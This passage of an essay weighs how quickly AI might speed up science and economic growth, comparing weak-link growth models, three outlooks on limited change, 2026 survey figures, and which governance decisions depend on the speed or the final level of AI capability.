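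Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the more basic criticism that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have every reason to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers, which could grow much faster than the human workforce, and does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 for this reason.

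Both sides could accept that weak links limit total output. They disagree about how quickly AI will take over the last few tasks, and we can learn little about that from seventy years of data on tractors, looms and computers. The weak-links argument is strongest against the idea that AI could transform the economy by becoming extremely good at a few things.

### Three pictures of limited change

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to transform the world very fast, but within limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of AI systems, each more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He thinks they would contribute a great deal but would not transform the world within days. He predicts that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

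Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He therefore thinks that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate.

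Amodei doesn't expect a thousandfold speed-up, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, trials on people take years, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Some fields also lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He expects AI to get round many of these limits over time, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

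In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) predict a similar speed-up across technology as a whole, with a century of progress in less than a decade. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. Once AI does as much thinking as people, the combined effort would grow at close to AI's rate. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, including drug development, to speed up less.

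"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the danger of technology speeding up while people think no faster. It imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

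The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products each happen at a different pace. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, and think AI will transform the economy over decades, however quickly the methods improve.

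| Picture | Prediction the other two do not make | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A few basic discoveries make biology and medicine advance about ten times as fast | Many new laboratory techniques, but no faster arrival of treatments |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | So many fields advance together that governments face a rapid series of decisions they cannot easily reverse | Fast progress only in subjects where computers can check the answers |
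| Narayanan and Kapoor | Even far more capable AI takes decades to spread through the economy | Firms handing over whole occupations within a few years |

The slow adoption of electricity is a good guide to how trust, liability and regulation could delay AI's effects, because these depend on people. It is a worse guide to how long it would take to redesign a factory or an office, because a sufficiently capable AI system might do that work itself. Amodei's scenario and MacAskill and Moorhouse's may instead underestimate the delay, because both begin with AI that can do nearly everything a researcher does, and the last few abilities may take the longest to develop.

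### Solved problems and unchanged firms

The economic figures for 2026 are far less dramatic than the year's proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and other famous conjectures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, which is less than 0.3 per cent of extra output a year.

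We would expect this contrast from a narrow acceleration, since a mathematician can produce a proof without a factory, clinical trial or planning permission. It also shows that AI can make a historic advance in reasoning while most firms notice nothing, so we can't reliably infer economic change from the proofs, or AI's progress in reasoning from the economic figures.

We cannot yet tell from this evidence which of the three pictures is right. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gap between invention and adoption, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect mathematics to move first, and Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when AI can direct laboratory work as well as solve problems. The survey is also too old to capture any effect of the autumn's results, since Cunningham and colleagues cited it in September and the executives were describing years when AI was much weaker. Output figures may also miss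 some benefits. The economists cite an estimate that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than they earn for their providers.

### What depends on speed, and what on the final level

Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers that Ord associates with an intelligence explosion. AI capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research, company deliberation or public understanding. If each new model were a much larger step up from the last, society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. Leads would also matter more, because a company six months behind its rival would be behind by what used to be five years of progress.

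None of these problems requires a distant ceiling, and several decisions depend mainly on speed:

- **Public procedure.** The US drug regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting. At ten times the usual pace, that would be equivalent to five months of progress.
- **Help for workers.** Cunningham and colleagues think the cost of moving people into new jobs may rise with the speed of change, as some economists believe it did when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing.
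- **Preparation.** MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to spread data centres and chip production among themselves before an explosion, so that no small group can control the most advanced AI. There might be no time to arrange this later.

Other decisions depend on how capable AI finally becomes. If machines can eventually do all work, labour's share of income falls towards zero in most of Trammell and Korinek's models, whether the change takes five years or fifty. Governments would need another way to distribute income. If AI stopped short of that level, most people could still live on their wages. Laws on property in space or the rights of digital minds would matter much more if AI went far beyond its present abilities. AI's final capabilities also determine which weapons it could help design and whether people could still control it.

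If AI could improve without limit, every safeguard might eventually become obsolete and the leading company's advantage could keep growing. If AI stopped improving at some level, researchers could in time develop safeguards for the most capable systems possible. Slower companies might also catch up, though the leader might use its temporary advantage to prevent this.

Some of the restrictions Ord lists limit how fast AI capability can rise, and others limit how high. A cap on the monthly increase would give institutions time to respond, but would not stop AI from eventually reaching a dangerous level. A mandatory pause at a chosen level would address that danger, but companies could still reach the chosen level very quickly.

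Slow economic growth would not necessarily give people enough time to make these decisions. According to a Princeton summary of Jones and Tonetti's work, weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, which might let people deal with inequality and the risk of human extinction first. But Jones warns that weak links may bring the risks forward while delaying the benefits. An attacker has to break only one link, whereas raising output requires improving nearly all of them. An AI system with superhuman programming skills could help someone break into a bank network or a virology laboratory long before it had much effect on economic growth.
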